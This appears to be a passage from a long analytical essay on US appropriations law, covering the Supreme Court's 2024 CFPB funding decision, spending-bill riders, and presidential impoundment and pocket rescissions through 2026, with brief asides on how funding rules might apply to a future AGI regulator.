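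Wilson objected to what he called a "self-actualizing, perpetual funding mechanism". The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, which does not depend on Congress for funding either, so Wilson considered the bureau doubly insulated from Congress. Congress had also barred its appropriations committees from reviewing the funds and had written in the statute that they should not be treated as "appropriated monies". Wilson accepted that description. He reasoned that the Constitution requires an appropriation made by law, and that a law alone cannot be enough because otherwise no statute could violate the clause.

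Courts had previously used the Appropriations Clause against officials who spent money without Congress's permission. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court, and perhaps the first court of any kind, to conclude that Congress itself could violate the clause.

### A source and a purpose

On May 16, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7–2 in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. Both sides agreed that the bureau was spending public money under a statute, so the case depended on whether that statute was an "appropriation".

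Thomas started with dictionaries. At the time, to appropriate something meant to assign it to a particular use, and none of the definitions mentioned an amount or a time limit. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Appropriations Clause* (2024), objects that the dictionary he relied on most dates from 1828, four decades after the Constitution.

His historical evidence was stronger. Even after Parliament won control of the Crown's money, it often granted sums "not exceeding" a stated figure and let ministers spend less. American state legislatures sometimes allowed just as much discretion. In 1784 Virginia made £10,000 a year available to its executive for unforeseen expenses, and in 1786 Massachusetts set aside a third of certain revenue simply for the needs of government.

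Thomas gave most weight to the early federal government. In 1789 Congress let customs collectors live on fees and commissions. A collector charged $2.50 when a ship of 100 tons or more entered port and 20 cents for a permit to land goods. In the largest ports, collectors also earned half a percent of the money they passed to the Treasury. A 1792 law let the Post Office use postage to pay for carrying the mail. Neither service needed Congress's permission each year to continue.

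Thomas drew his two-part test from this record: an appropriation must identify a source of public money and designate a purpose for it. The CFPB's statute does both, since it names the combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System as the source and says the money is to pay the bureau's expenses in carrying out its duties.

### The lenders' three objections

The associations argued that the bureau, rather than Congress, decided how much it received. Thomas answered that Congress had decided by setting a ceiling, which was then 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The director could only choose to take less, as officials could under the "not exceeding" grants of the 1790s. The lenders' lawyer, Noel Francisco, called the ceiling so high that it was almost irrelevant, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *How Much Is Too Much?* But in fiscal year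 2022 the bureau drew $641.5 million out of a possible $734 million, or 87 percent, which is close enough to the ceiling to restrain an agency that wants to grow.

The lenders also objected that the funding never expired, so neither chamber of Congress could stop it by withholding a vote. Thomas replied that the Constitution sets a time limit only on money for armies. The lenders argued that the bureau differed from the early Post Office, whose customers could refuse to buy its services. Thomas replied that customers' choices did not affect whether Congress had made an appropriation.

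At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that Congress could change the bureau's funding whenever it liked. The lenders conceded this, insideARM reported. Wilson had already rejected that defense because Congress can always change a law that gives away its own powers, so its ability to do so cannot make such a law valid. His logic was right, but it matters only if the law was invalid to begin with.

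The associations' last objection was that if Congress could fund one regulator this way, it could do the same for every civilian agency and leave the executive with no meaningful financial check. Thomas did not deny that Congress could, but he replied that the associations expected too much from the Appropriations Clause. The clause appears in a list of things the government may not do, so it restricts Congress's power over money but is not the source of that power. Chabot (2026) observes that most jurists trace the spending power to Congress's authority to provide for the general welfare, although the clause granting that authority never mentions a power to spend.

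### Two concurring opinions

Justice Elena Kagan agreed with Thomas but thought he should have considered later history too. In an opinion that Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined, she argued that Congress had funded agencies flexibly throughout American history. In 1862 it gave the army $76.5 million to divide among various expenses as events required. By 1880 it had passed 138 statutes with standing appropriations. In 1934 it gave the president $950 million for projects of his choosing. Federal bank regulators had long operated without ordinary appropriations, and the CFPB took over most of its powers from them, so Kagan was not surprised that it was funded similarly.

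Her evidence shows that standing money and broad discretion are both old, but not that Congress had ever combined them as it did at the CFPB. She did not claim to have found an exact match. The *Harvard Law Review* comment also objects that Kagan never explained how many examples make a tradition. The Fifth Circuit had reviewed the same two centuries and found a tradition of exclusive congressional control.

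Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing alone, would have relied less on history. She wrote that the bureau's statute met the plain terms of the clause and that judges should not look for limits the text does not contain. She also wrote that Congress had wanted to keep powerful firms from capturing the annual budget process, and that payday lenders were exactly the sort of firms whose influence it may have feared. In her view, letting them overturn the design would defeat its purpose. She added that she was not endorsing the policy, which was a matter for voters.

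### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the majority had made the Appropriations Clause meaningless. He read "appropriation" as a technical term whose meaning came from Parliament's long struggle to control the Crown, and wrote that the CFPB had a degree of financial autonomy that a Stuart king would envy. He warned that the majority's reading would allow Congress to let the executive draw as much money as it wanted, from any source Congress named, "until the end of time".

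Alito's strongest argument was his comparison with the early agencies. The Post Office had one narrow job, Congress fixed its postage rates in detail, and the postmaster had to hand any surplus to the Treasury every quarter. Customs officers worked under similar rules. The CFPB, by contrast, enforces 18 older statutes plus a broad ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. It may keep and invest what it does not spend, and by September 2022 it had built up nearly $340 million. Alito also disputed the examples from the states, because the legislatures of Massachusetts and Virginia elected the state treasurer every year and so kept some control over the money.

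Thomas replied that Alito never said what "appropriation" means. If the clause requires legislative control over the source and use of public money, he argued, Congress exercises that control when it passes a law naming both. This is a fair answer to Alito's definition, but it does not address his point about surpluses. A postmaster who returned the balance every three months had less room to act against Congress's wishes than a CFPB director with a reserve.

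Thomas considered each feature of the bureau's funding separately and found an old precedent for it, while Alito asked whether any agency had ever had all those features together. The Court had also looked at the bureau as a whole in *Seila Law*, the 2020 case about the director's removal. *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* argues that the justices should have intervened, as they had in *Seila Law* and in an earlier case about appointments that President Obama made without the Senate.

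Alito had joined the majority in *Seila Law*, but he thought the decision had made the funding problem worse, because a president who could fire the director at will could also tell the director how much money to request and what to spend it on.

### Whether the test excludes anything

At oral argument, the justices looked for the limit of the government's position. Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar, arguing for the government, said Congress need not state an amount but would have to specify a purpose, according to the National Law Review. Gorsuch asked whether a president could then take a trillion dollars. Kagan raised the figure to a quadrillion, many times the size of the world economy. Prelogar said such an appropriation would be valid, though she called it "a question for a different day", as Hinshaw reports. *Appropriations Clause* concludes that such a scheme would pass the majority's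 test, and that it is difficult to imagine one that would fail. *"Appropriate" Appropriations Challenges after Community Financial* (Squitieri 2024) calls the requirements "rather lax".

The test excludes spending that no statute authorizes. Charles I's ship money would fail it, and so would a president's decision to spend one agency's fees on a program Congress never authorized them for. The clause therefore still binds officials tightly, but it hardly limits Congress, because the stated purpose can cover everything an agency does. If the agency's mandate is vague, so is the appropriation, and the Court accepted a vague appropriation for the CFPB.

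The test would have been stronger if it had required Congress to set a limit on the amount. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, wrote in 1795 that an appropriation is made by law when a law fixes the purpose, the limit and the fund. Chabot (2024) quotes him in support of the ruling, since the CFPB's statute fixed all three. But the Court's test requires only a purpose and a fund, even though Thomas relied on the statute's limit to answer the objection about amount.

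The alternative had problems too. Neither Wilson nor Alito said which features, or how many, would make a funding law unconstitutional. Wilson wrote that wherever the line was, the bureau had crossed it. That standard would have given judges little guidance in reviewing dozens of agencies. Alito also distinguished the CFPB from bank regulators that charge the firms they supervise. On his reasoning, a levy on lenders would have been easier to defend, despite a greater risk of capture by the industry.

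The majority had the better legal argument, mainly because Congress has funded some agencies without annual votes since 1789. Although Congress has that freedom, it still requires most agencies to return each year for funding. Alito's warning is more persuasive as advice to legislators about ceilings and surpluses than as a rule for courts to enforce. The Appropriations Clause would not prevent Congress from giving an American AGI authority a standing appropriation if Congress specified the money's source and purpose.

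### What the Court left open

The Appropriations Clause covers only money "drawn from the Treasury". Thomas did not define the Treasury, but he held that the bureau's money counted because the Federal Reserve would otherwise have paid its surplus into the government's general fund. A body whose income would never have gone into that fund might argue that the clause does not apply to it. Thomas also said there may be other constitutional checks on how Congress creates and funds an agency, but he did not name any. Alito found this odd, because the Fifth Circuit had relied on the separation of powers as well as on the clause.

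The Court accepted the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" as a source of funding for the CFPB without saying whether "earnings" meant revenue or profit. A judge in Washington decided in December 2025 that it meant revenue. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) rejects that reading. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a California judge also ruled against the administration in March 2026.

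### Two years for armies

The time limit Thomas relied on is in Article I, Section 8, which lets Congress "raise and support Armies" but limits any appropriation for that use to two years. A new House of Representatives takes office every two years, so each one can refuse to keep funding the army. Hamilton explained in *Federalist* 26 that Congress could not give the executive permanent funds for an army even if it wanted to. The navy has no such limit. Madison argued that a government could never turn a navy against its own people's liberties, as Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* recounts.

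Government lawyers have since greatly narrowed the two-year limit. In a 1904 dispute about patent royalties on guns, the solicitor general advised that the limit did not cover equipment. The attorney general extended that reasoning to aircraft in 1948, and a future government might extend it to military AI. In 1973 GAO called this interpretation a "very strict construction", which left only personnel and operations under the limit, according to Just Security's *The Army Clause*. Critics reply that early Congresses paid for cannons and horses in the same short-term laws as soldiers' wages. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the interpretation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024).

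In 2025 Congress gave the military $156 billion to spend over four years. Much of it is for equipment, so whether most of the money breaks the rule depends on the 1904 opinion. But several billion dollars went to personnel and operations, and that money would exceed the limit even on the government's narrow reading.

The CFPB ruling may make the two-year limit on army appropriations harder to avoid. A Senate bill, the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026, would fund agencies automatically for 14 days at a time whenever Congress missed its funding deadline. GAO argued in the 1980s that automatic funding could cover the armed forces because each renewal would be a new appropriation. Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026), in *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot*, answer that under Thomas's definition the appropriation is the statute itself, not each renewal, and the statute could fund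 an army for decades without another vote. They think the same bill would be constitutional for education or health.

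## How spending bills steer agency policy

Members of Congress who dislike a regulation can stop it without cutting the regulator's budget, by adding a rider to a spending bill that bars the agency from using its money for that purpose. Riders are therefore good evidence on whether annual budgets mainly discipline agencies or distort their decisions.

### "None of the funds"

Most riders begin "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used" and then name an activity. These limitation riders are worded this way because House rules generally prohibit changing existing law in a spending bill but let the House refuse to pay for something. A regulation or criminal law targeted by such a rider stays in place, but the agency cannot pay anyone to enforce it.

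Riders on spending bills cover many subjects. The 2026 law that funds NASA and the Justice and Commerce Departments forbids spending on promoting tobacco exports, on justifying torture and on computer networks that do not block pornography (Congressional Record, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* sorts riders on regulation into four types. Some stop one proposed rule, some bar regulation in a whole area, some prevent enforcement, and some make an agency meet a condition before it acts.

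A separate bill to stop a regulation can die in committee, fall short of 60 votes in the Senate or be vetoed. Legislators can instead attach the measure to a spending bill as a rider. If the spending bill fails, part of the government may close, so opponents have to decide whether blocking the rider is worth a shutdown. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2017) links the rise of riders to a shortage of other ways to get things done, since Congress was passing fewer ordinary laws and had banned earmarks, which reserve money for a legislator's chosen project. The ban cannot fully explain the use of riders, because Congress brought earmarks back in 2021 and has continued to write riders.

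A rider that restricts the money in one year's law normally expires with that money. Many still last for decades, because legislators usually start from the previous year's text and would have to renegotiate an old bargain to remove a clause. Stopgap laws renew riders automatically. The U.S. Congress's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* extended funding "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) listed the few provisions that would not continue. An established rider therefore tends to survive when Congress cannot agree on anything new, which gives it some of the protection of a standing appropriation.

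### Corporate political spending

In 2011 ten law professors asked the SEC to make public companies tell shareholders what they spend on politics. The request drew more than a million comments, most of them supportive. The SEC put the idea on its agenda and then dropped it in 2013.

In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the budget law for 2016. It barred the SEC from using its money to "finalize, issue, or implement" any rule on disclosing political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt organizations or dues to trade associations. The gifts and dues matter because a company can use them to pay for political campaigning through these groups without appearing as a donor.

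Congress kept renewing the clause, even in 2022, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers but needed Republican votes to pass a spending bill in the Senate. The House's spending bill for 2026 included it again. Americans for Financial Reform (2025), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, objected that the clause keeps investors and the public from learning about corporate political spending.

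The rider is only part of the reason the SEC has never issued the rule. The agency dropped the idea two years before the rider existed, and its Republican majority from 2017 to 2020 was unlikely to revive it. The rider probably mattered most between 2021 and 2024, when a Democratic majority adopted a rule on climate disclosure but none on political spending.

### Medical marijuana

Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but most states allow its medical use. In May 2014 the House voted 219 to 189 to add a rider to a spending bill to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws. The rider became law that December. The 2026 version names every state except Idaho, Kansas and Nebraska, and forbids the department to spend money "to prevent any of them from implementing their own laws" on medical marijuana.

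The Justice Department argued that it could still prosecute individual growers and sellers, since such prosecutions did not stop a state from having its own law. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, ruling that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law. But the court warned that their conduct was still a federal crime. If Congress let the rider lapse, prosecutors could charge them for what they had done while it was in force, usually up to five years after the conduct.

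Opponents can also try to weaken the rider each time it comes up for renewal. A House draft kept the rider but let the department enforce a law with heavier penalties for drug offenses near schools and certain other places. *DOJ Budget Advances with Restrictions on Rescheduling, Medical Cannabis Businesses*, in mg Magazine, called this change a possible "poison pill".

House Republicans have also tried to stop the department from moving marijuana into a less restricted legal category, which President Trump had ordered it to do. House and Senate negotiators dropped that proposal in January 2026 and kept the older rider, Marijuana Moment reported. The proposal returned in the House's 2027 spending bill for the department, which a committee approved 32 to 28.

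### Working with China on technology

Another rider in the same 2026 law bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company. Congress first passed the rider in 2011 at the urging of Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. The 2026 law dates to January 23, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

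The ban has two exceptions. Congress can authorize a project by law, or NASA or the White House office can consult the FBI and certify that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology important to national or economic security. They must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations, and they must give Congress 30 days' notice. The White House office also advises the president on AI, so a joint American and Chinese AI safety program run from that office would need either a law or a certification. The rider does not cover the State Department, which could still hold talks.

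Officials have both defied the rider and applied it too broadly. In 2011 the White House office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. Congress's auditors concluded that this broke the law, while Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not control the president's diplomacy in this way. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system. They reversed the decision after Wolf complained that the rider did not require NASA to exclude them.

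Congress has been more cautious about AI. Representative Maxine Waters proposed barring the use of the bill's money to override state AI laws (*Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security*, 2026). *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) does not list her proposal among the main AI provisions of the package that the House passed in February. Most of the provisions it does list are requests for information, such as a Treasury report on using AI against money laundering.

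### What researchers have measured

*Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), by the political scientist Jason MacDonald, is the best-known research on how much riders matter. MacDonald argues that riders give congressional majorities more influence over agencies than earlier research had recognized. In his theory, riders produce policies that most legislators prefer to those they would get otherwise. He tested the theory by analyzing how many riders appeared in spending bills.

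Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rule's strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10. An agency and the president want 8, while the majority in Congress wants 3. Without riders, the agency chooses 8 and the president vetoes any bill to weaken the rule. With a rider, the majority can keep the rule at 0, which it prefers to 8 because 0 is closer to 3. If the agency expects this, it can choose a level just below 6, which the majority slightly prefers to no rule. The threat of a rider has then made the rule about a quarter less strict, even though no rider was enacted.

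The example assumes that the president will not veto a whole spending bill over one clause. It also suggests that counting riders understates their influence, just as a threat that worked may not show up in an agency's budget history.

A later study, MacDonald's *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, examined riders from 1989 to 2009 that forbade regulations. The results supported the idea that riders help Congress most under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress and ordinary laws are hardest to pass. Riders on foreign aid once dealt only with contracts and budgets, but more recently they have spread to a wide range of foreign and domestic policy.

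These studies are better evidence that riders give Congress power than that Congress uses that power well. A majority could use the same clause to stop an agency from exceeding its mandate or to reward a donor.

### Elected control or hidden favors

A 2026 dispute over federal grants strongly supports the case for riders as democratic control. In May, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would require senior political appointees to approve grants. Scientists feared that the appointees would overrule expert reviewers. Senators wrote a temporary block on the rule into the stopgap spending bill, although some Republicans objected to limiting the president's authority over grants, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The bill passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, APPA reported, and the president signed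 it on September 2. In this case the annual budget protected expert judgment from political control, though supporters of independent funding usually fear it will do the opposite.

The block on the proposed OMB grants rule is narrow. Some agencies are writing parts of the rule into their own policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from the biologists' group AIBS. The block expires on December 11, and another campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would renew it.

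Critics have long objected to how Congress passes riders. In *Regulation of Government Agencies Through Limitation Riders*, Devins (1987) argued that the appropriations process prevents full consideration of policy, though he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. The SEC clause fits his complaint because it was a few lines in an act of about 2,000 pages that funded most of the government. A member who wanted the disclosure rule had to accept the clause or vote against everything else. The Center for Progressive Reform sees anti-regulatory riders as serving corporate backers, but it too would welcome riders it thinks serve the public.

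Nelson (2017) argues in *Unfaithful Execution of the Law* that riders that restrict an agency's policy choices are unconstitutional. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a rider passes both chambers and goes to the president like any other legislation. Courts do enforce some limits on riders. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a rider that cut off the salaries of three named officials accused of subversion, because it punished them without a trial.

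The recorded House vote in 2014 is good evidence that the marijuana rider had majority support. No such vote shows that a majority of both chambers wanted the SEC clause for its own sake, and the clause spared companies from a disclosure that many of them opposed. Annual budgets can therefore discipline agencies or distort their policies, depending partly on how Congress adopts a rider. Separate recorded votes on new riders would make favors harder to hide, although congressional leaders would resist anything that made spending bills harder to pass.

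### What self-funding changes

Congress can restrict a self-funded body by ordinary law. In 2017 it canceled a CFPB rule that would have let more consumers bring group lawsuits against financial firms. It did this without changing the bureau's funding, using a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate overturn a recent regulation.

A rider usually restricts only the money in its own spending bill, so it has no effect on a body that gets none of that money. Congress can write a broader rider, and its clause on exporting gun parts to Canada covers money from "this Act or any other Act". House precedents treat such wording as a change to the law, so a member can object to it unless the House waives its rules, which it often does. A broad rider could bind a self-funded regulator, and attaching it to a bill that must pass would still make it easier to enact.

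But the regulator's money would no longer depend on that bill. If the bill failed, an annually funded agency might have to close, while a self-funded one would continue without the new restriction. The head of a self-funded agency would also have less reason to follow informal instructions. Most of the AI provisions that Pagano and colleagues list are in statements explaining the spending package, which do not bind agencies as a law does. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* describes how agencies usually comply anyway because they are concerned about their next budget. An AGI authority with its own income could more safely ignore such requests, including reasonable ones for information.

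Congress may still be able to use spending bills to influence a body that charges fees. The 2026 law requires the agencies it funds to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before they redirect money, including fee income, to a new program. Legislators can also influence such a body through another agency. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American companies, gets much of its money from fees on those companies, but the SEC reviews its budget. A House bill for 2026 would have barred the SEC from reviewing or approving that budget until the board withdrew a standard on disclosing income taxes.

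Self-funding can also make a restriction last longer. If Congress has to limit a body by permanent law instead of an annual rider, opponents of the limit may get more chance to debate it before it passes. But once passed, the limit does not expire, so they need a new law to remove it.

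## When the executive refuses to spend what the legislature granted

Presidents have sometimes blocked spending without any rider by holding back money that Congress had approved, so an agency can run short even if it wins every budget vote.

### Nixon and the sewage plants

Presidents impounded money long before Richard Nixon. In 1803 Thomas Jefferson told Congress that he had not yet spent $50,000 meant for gunboats, because the danger on the Mississippi had passed. Several later presidents declined to buy weapons they did not want. Nixon went further by impounding money for domestic programs that Congress had refused to end. In early 1973 his budget office reported withholding $8.7 billion. That count left out $6 billion for sewage treatment, so the total was close to $15 billion, or about 6 percent of what the government spent that year.

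The sewage money came from a clean water bill that Nixon had vetoed in October 1972 because of its cost. Congress overrode the veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, by 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. The law provided $11 billion over two years to help cities build treatment plants, but Nixon still told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hand out only $5 billion.

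New York City, which was due a share, sued the agency. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled without dissent that the agency had to allot the full amount. But the government's lawyers had relied only on the wording of the clean water law, so the justices did not decide whether the Constitution lets a president refuse to spend.

Nixon had called that constitutional right "absolutely clear", but his own Justice Department had advised otherwise. In 1969 William Rehnquist, then a department lawyer and later chief justice, wrote that neither reason nor precedent supported a general power to refuse to spend. He thought the president might have that power if the spending interfered with his command of the armed forces or conduct of foreign affairs, a possible exception that became important in 2025.

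### The rules of 1974

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act before the Court ruled. Nixon signed it on July 12, 1974, four weeks before he resigned. The act allows two kinds of impoundment, and the president must report both to Congress.

A deferral is a temporary delay in spending. The president may defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it. A deferral cannot last past the end of the fiscal year, and disliking the program is not a lawful reason for one.

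The original Act let presidents defer spending for policy reasons, but either chamber could veto the deferral. After *Chadha* ended such one-chamber vetoes, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the power to defer for policy reasons was invalid too, because Congress would not have granted it without the veto. Congress then wrote that limit into the Act.

To cancel money permanently, the president needs a new law. He sends Congress a "special message" listing the amounts and may withhold them for 45 days while Congress considers the request. Recesses of more than three days do not count, so the period can last much longer than 45 calendar days. The Act also limits Senate debate on a bill that approves the request, so the bill can pass by a simple majority. If Congress does not pass the bill in time, the president must release the money.

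By March 2025 presidents had sent 243 special messages, according to Axios' *What is pocket rescission* (2025). Congress has often ignored them. Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion, and in July 2025 it agreed to cancel about $9 billion, including money for public broadcasting. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) notes that this was the first time since 1992 that a president had used the Act to get such a bill passed.

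### The hold on aid to Ukraine

These rules depend on the president telling Congress about a delay, which the White House did not do when it held back military aid to Ukraine in 2019. Congress had given the Defense Department $250 million to help Ukraine's armed forces. The White House budget office releases agencies' money by period or by project through documents called apportionments, and officials may not spend more than these allow. Starting on July 25, the office added footnotes to the apportionments that made about $214 million of the aid unavailable.

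On the same day, Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination. The White House also held back State Department aid, which brought the total to $391 million. It released the money on September 11, after members of Congress had started asking about the delay. By then the Defense Department had less than three weeks left in the fiscal year to sign contracts, and it could not commit about $35 million in time. Congress had to extend the deadline so that money would not expire.

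The budget office described the hold as a "programmatic delay", a pause to work out how best to spend the money. GAO disagreed, concluding in January 2020 that the office had withheld the aid for policy reasons, which the Act does not allow. The House had already impeached Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, and the Senate acquitted him that February. GAO's decision came four months after the money was released, so it could not have helped Ukraine. The episode also showed that withholding money late in the fiscal year can cause part of an appropriation to lapse, even if the president eventually releases it.

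### Running out the clock

A president can deliberately exploit that risk through a pocket rescission, which GAO describes as asking Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before anyone can use it. The name comes from the pocket veto, in which a president defeats a bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress has adjourned.

Trump has done this twice in his second term. His 2025 message reached the House 33 days before the money expired and reached the Senate 11 days later, according to the National Taxpayers Union. GAO counted the 45 days from the later date. In 2026 he left Congress five days, while the House was in recess until after the November elections.

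| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $4.9 billion | $810 million |
| Message reaches the House | August 28 | September 25 |
| Message reaches the Senate | September 8 | September 25 |
| Money expires | September 30 | September 30 |
| 45-day period ends | October 23 | November 9 at the earliest |

The 2025 package consisted of foreign aid, including $3.2 billion in development grants, $838 million for peacekeeping, $520 million for the United Nations and $322 million for promoting democracy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. No Labels' *What Are “Pocket Rescissions,” and Are They Legal* lists only two earlier examples, $10 million under Gerald Ford and $850,000 under Jimmy Carter. Trump's 2025 package was nearly 500 times the size of Ford's.

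The maneuver works only if the money is still unspent in September. According to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026), Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, accused the budget office of withholding the 2026 money for months in order to cancel it. If she is right, the office broke the Act's rules on deferrals well before Trump sent his message.

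### The Supreme Court's order of September 2025

Aid organizations were already in court over foreign aid when the 2025 message arrived. On September 3, District Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to spend the expiring money. The administration appealed to the Supreme Court, which suspended the order for about $4 billion of the aid on September 26, with three justices dissenting.

The majority gave two short reasons. It thought the administration had sufficiently shown, at this early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act prevents private groups from bringing this kind of lawsuit. It also thought that making the administration release the money would harm the president's conduct of foreign affairs more than withholding it would harm the aid groups. The majority added that its order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits", as quoted in Roll Call's *Trump’s funding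 cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a clause in the Act preserves the rights of people who sue over impoundments. She also rejected the claim of harm to foreign affairs, reasoning that a president who has to spend money against his wishes is only obeying a spending law.

The Court therefore never decided whether a pocket rescission is legal. But the money expired four days later, so the temporary order had the same effect on the aid groups as a final one.

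### The cancellation of September 2026

The White House's second pocket rescission was about $810 million, though the White House rounded it up to nearly $1 billion and some news reports repeated that figure. More than half of the money came from the office that resettles refugees (Schneid, 2026, *What Is a ‘Pocket Rescission’?*). The rest included money for migrant students, minority-owned businesses and a Justice Department office that works to reduce racial tension (Freking and Cooper, 2026, *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*).

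Most of this money was for domestic programs, so the administration cannot easily rely on the foreign affairs argument that helped it in 2025. It can still argue that private groups cannot sue under the Act.

Three lawsuits followed within days. Ten housing organizations, led by the National Urban League, sued on September 29 over grants for advising home buyers, tenants and people facing foreclosure. Congress had provided $57.5 million for this work, and the administration was canceling $56.1 million of it, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The next day an association of education grant recipients sued over $24.9 million, and a group of states including California and Michigan filed a broader case in San Francisco.

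The groups had to hurry because appeals courts have allowed judges to keep expiring money available only if someone sues before the deadline. Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline for the housing money. She had not decided whether the cancellation was lawful, but she did not want the groups to lose the money while she considered it (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government had argued that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). This argument is less convincing because the government waited until five days before the deadline to announce the cancellation.

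By October 2 the housing case was moving fastest, and Cobb had given the administration until the end of the following week to respond, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). Her order covers about 7 percent of the $810 million.

### The legal case for and against

The administration's best argument comes from the text of the Act. Congress let the president withhold money for 45 days after asking to cancel it, and made no exception for money that expires sooner. Congress expressly barred deferrals from lasting beyond the end of the fiscal year, so its silence about rescission requests could mean that it chose not to limit them in the same way. The administration can also point out that GAO in the 1970s treated the possibility of money lapsing during the 45 days as a weakness in the Act, and did not formally conclude until 2018 that the Act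 forbids withholding money until it lapses.

Supporters also make a constitutional argument. They say that an appropriation has traditionally been a ceiling on spending, and that deciding how much to spend below it is part of the president's job of carrying out the law. Their favorite example is Jefferson's gunboats. But Congress had authorized Jefferson to build up to fifteen boats, which let him choose to build fewer, while the law gave Nixon no such choice about the sewage money.

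GAO answers the textual argument by citing another line of the Act, which requires the president to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill canceling it. Eloise Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown University, reads this requirement as having no exceptions. GAO also says in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, its review of the 2026 message, that the Act permits only temporary withholding and that Congress never gave up its power over spending.

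GAO has the stronger case because the other reading would let a president withhold any money due to expire on September 30, send Congress a message after the middle of August, and cancel the money without a vote. A law passed to stop impoundment would then make it easy for six weeks of every year. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual items of spending after signing them. Since Congress could not grant that power explicitly, it would be strange to infer a similar one from an older law that does not mention it.

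Critics sometimes claim more than the courts have decided. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* lists the courts among those that agree the administration's withholding is illegal, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on pocket rescissions. Democrats on the House Budget Committee cite *Train* against the practice in *“Pocket Rescissions” Are Illegal* (2025). *Train* shows that a president must obey a law that requires spending, but it does not settle what the Impoundment Control Act requires.

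### Who can sue

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, is the only person the Act names as able to sue the president. But the comptroller general must first notify Congress and then wait 25 days, not counting long recesses. That wait would barely have fitted into the 33 days before the 2025 money expired, and it could not have fitted in 2026. GAO has sued under the Act only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the Ford administration released the money.

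Without a lawsuit, GAO can only publish its opinion. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, responded to its 2026 finding by calling GAO "hyper partisan", and White House officials say GAO's opinions do not bind them. The president also nominates the comptroller general, for a single 15-year term, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. The last term ended in December 2025.

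The Supreme Court's 2025 order makes it harder for people who were expecting the money to rely on the Act in court. The housing groups have therefore added a free speech claim under the First Amendment, arguing that the administration is punishing them for their views on race and housing. The White House may have helped their case by calling one of the groups "radical left" in its announcement. But an agency whose inspectors lost their funding for no stated reason would have no similar claim.

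Individual members of Congress have even less chance in court. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that they generally cannot sue over a loss of Congress's power. A whole chamber may have a better claim, but its majority must be willing to sue a president who may lead their own party.

Congress could protect its appropriations without relying on the courts by changing the spending laws. It could allow more time to spend money that a president withholds, as it did for Ukraine in 2019, or forbid rescission requests in the last three months of the fiscal year. Republican leaders rejected both ideas after the 2025 cancellation, according to a Politico report that Executive Watch quotes. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that their Senate leader, John Thune, expects the courts to settle the matter.

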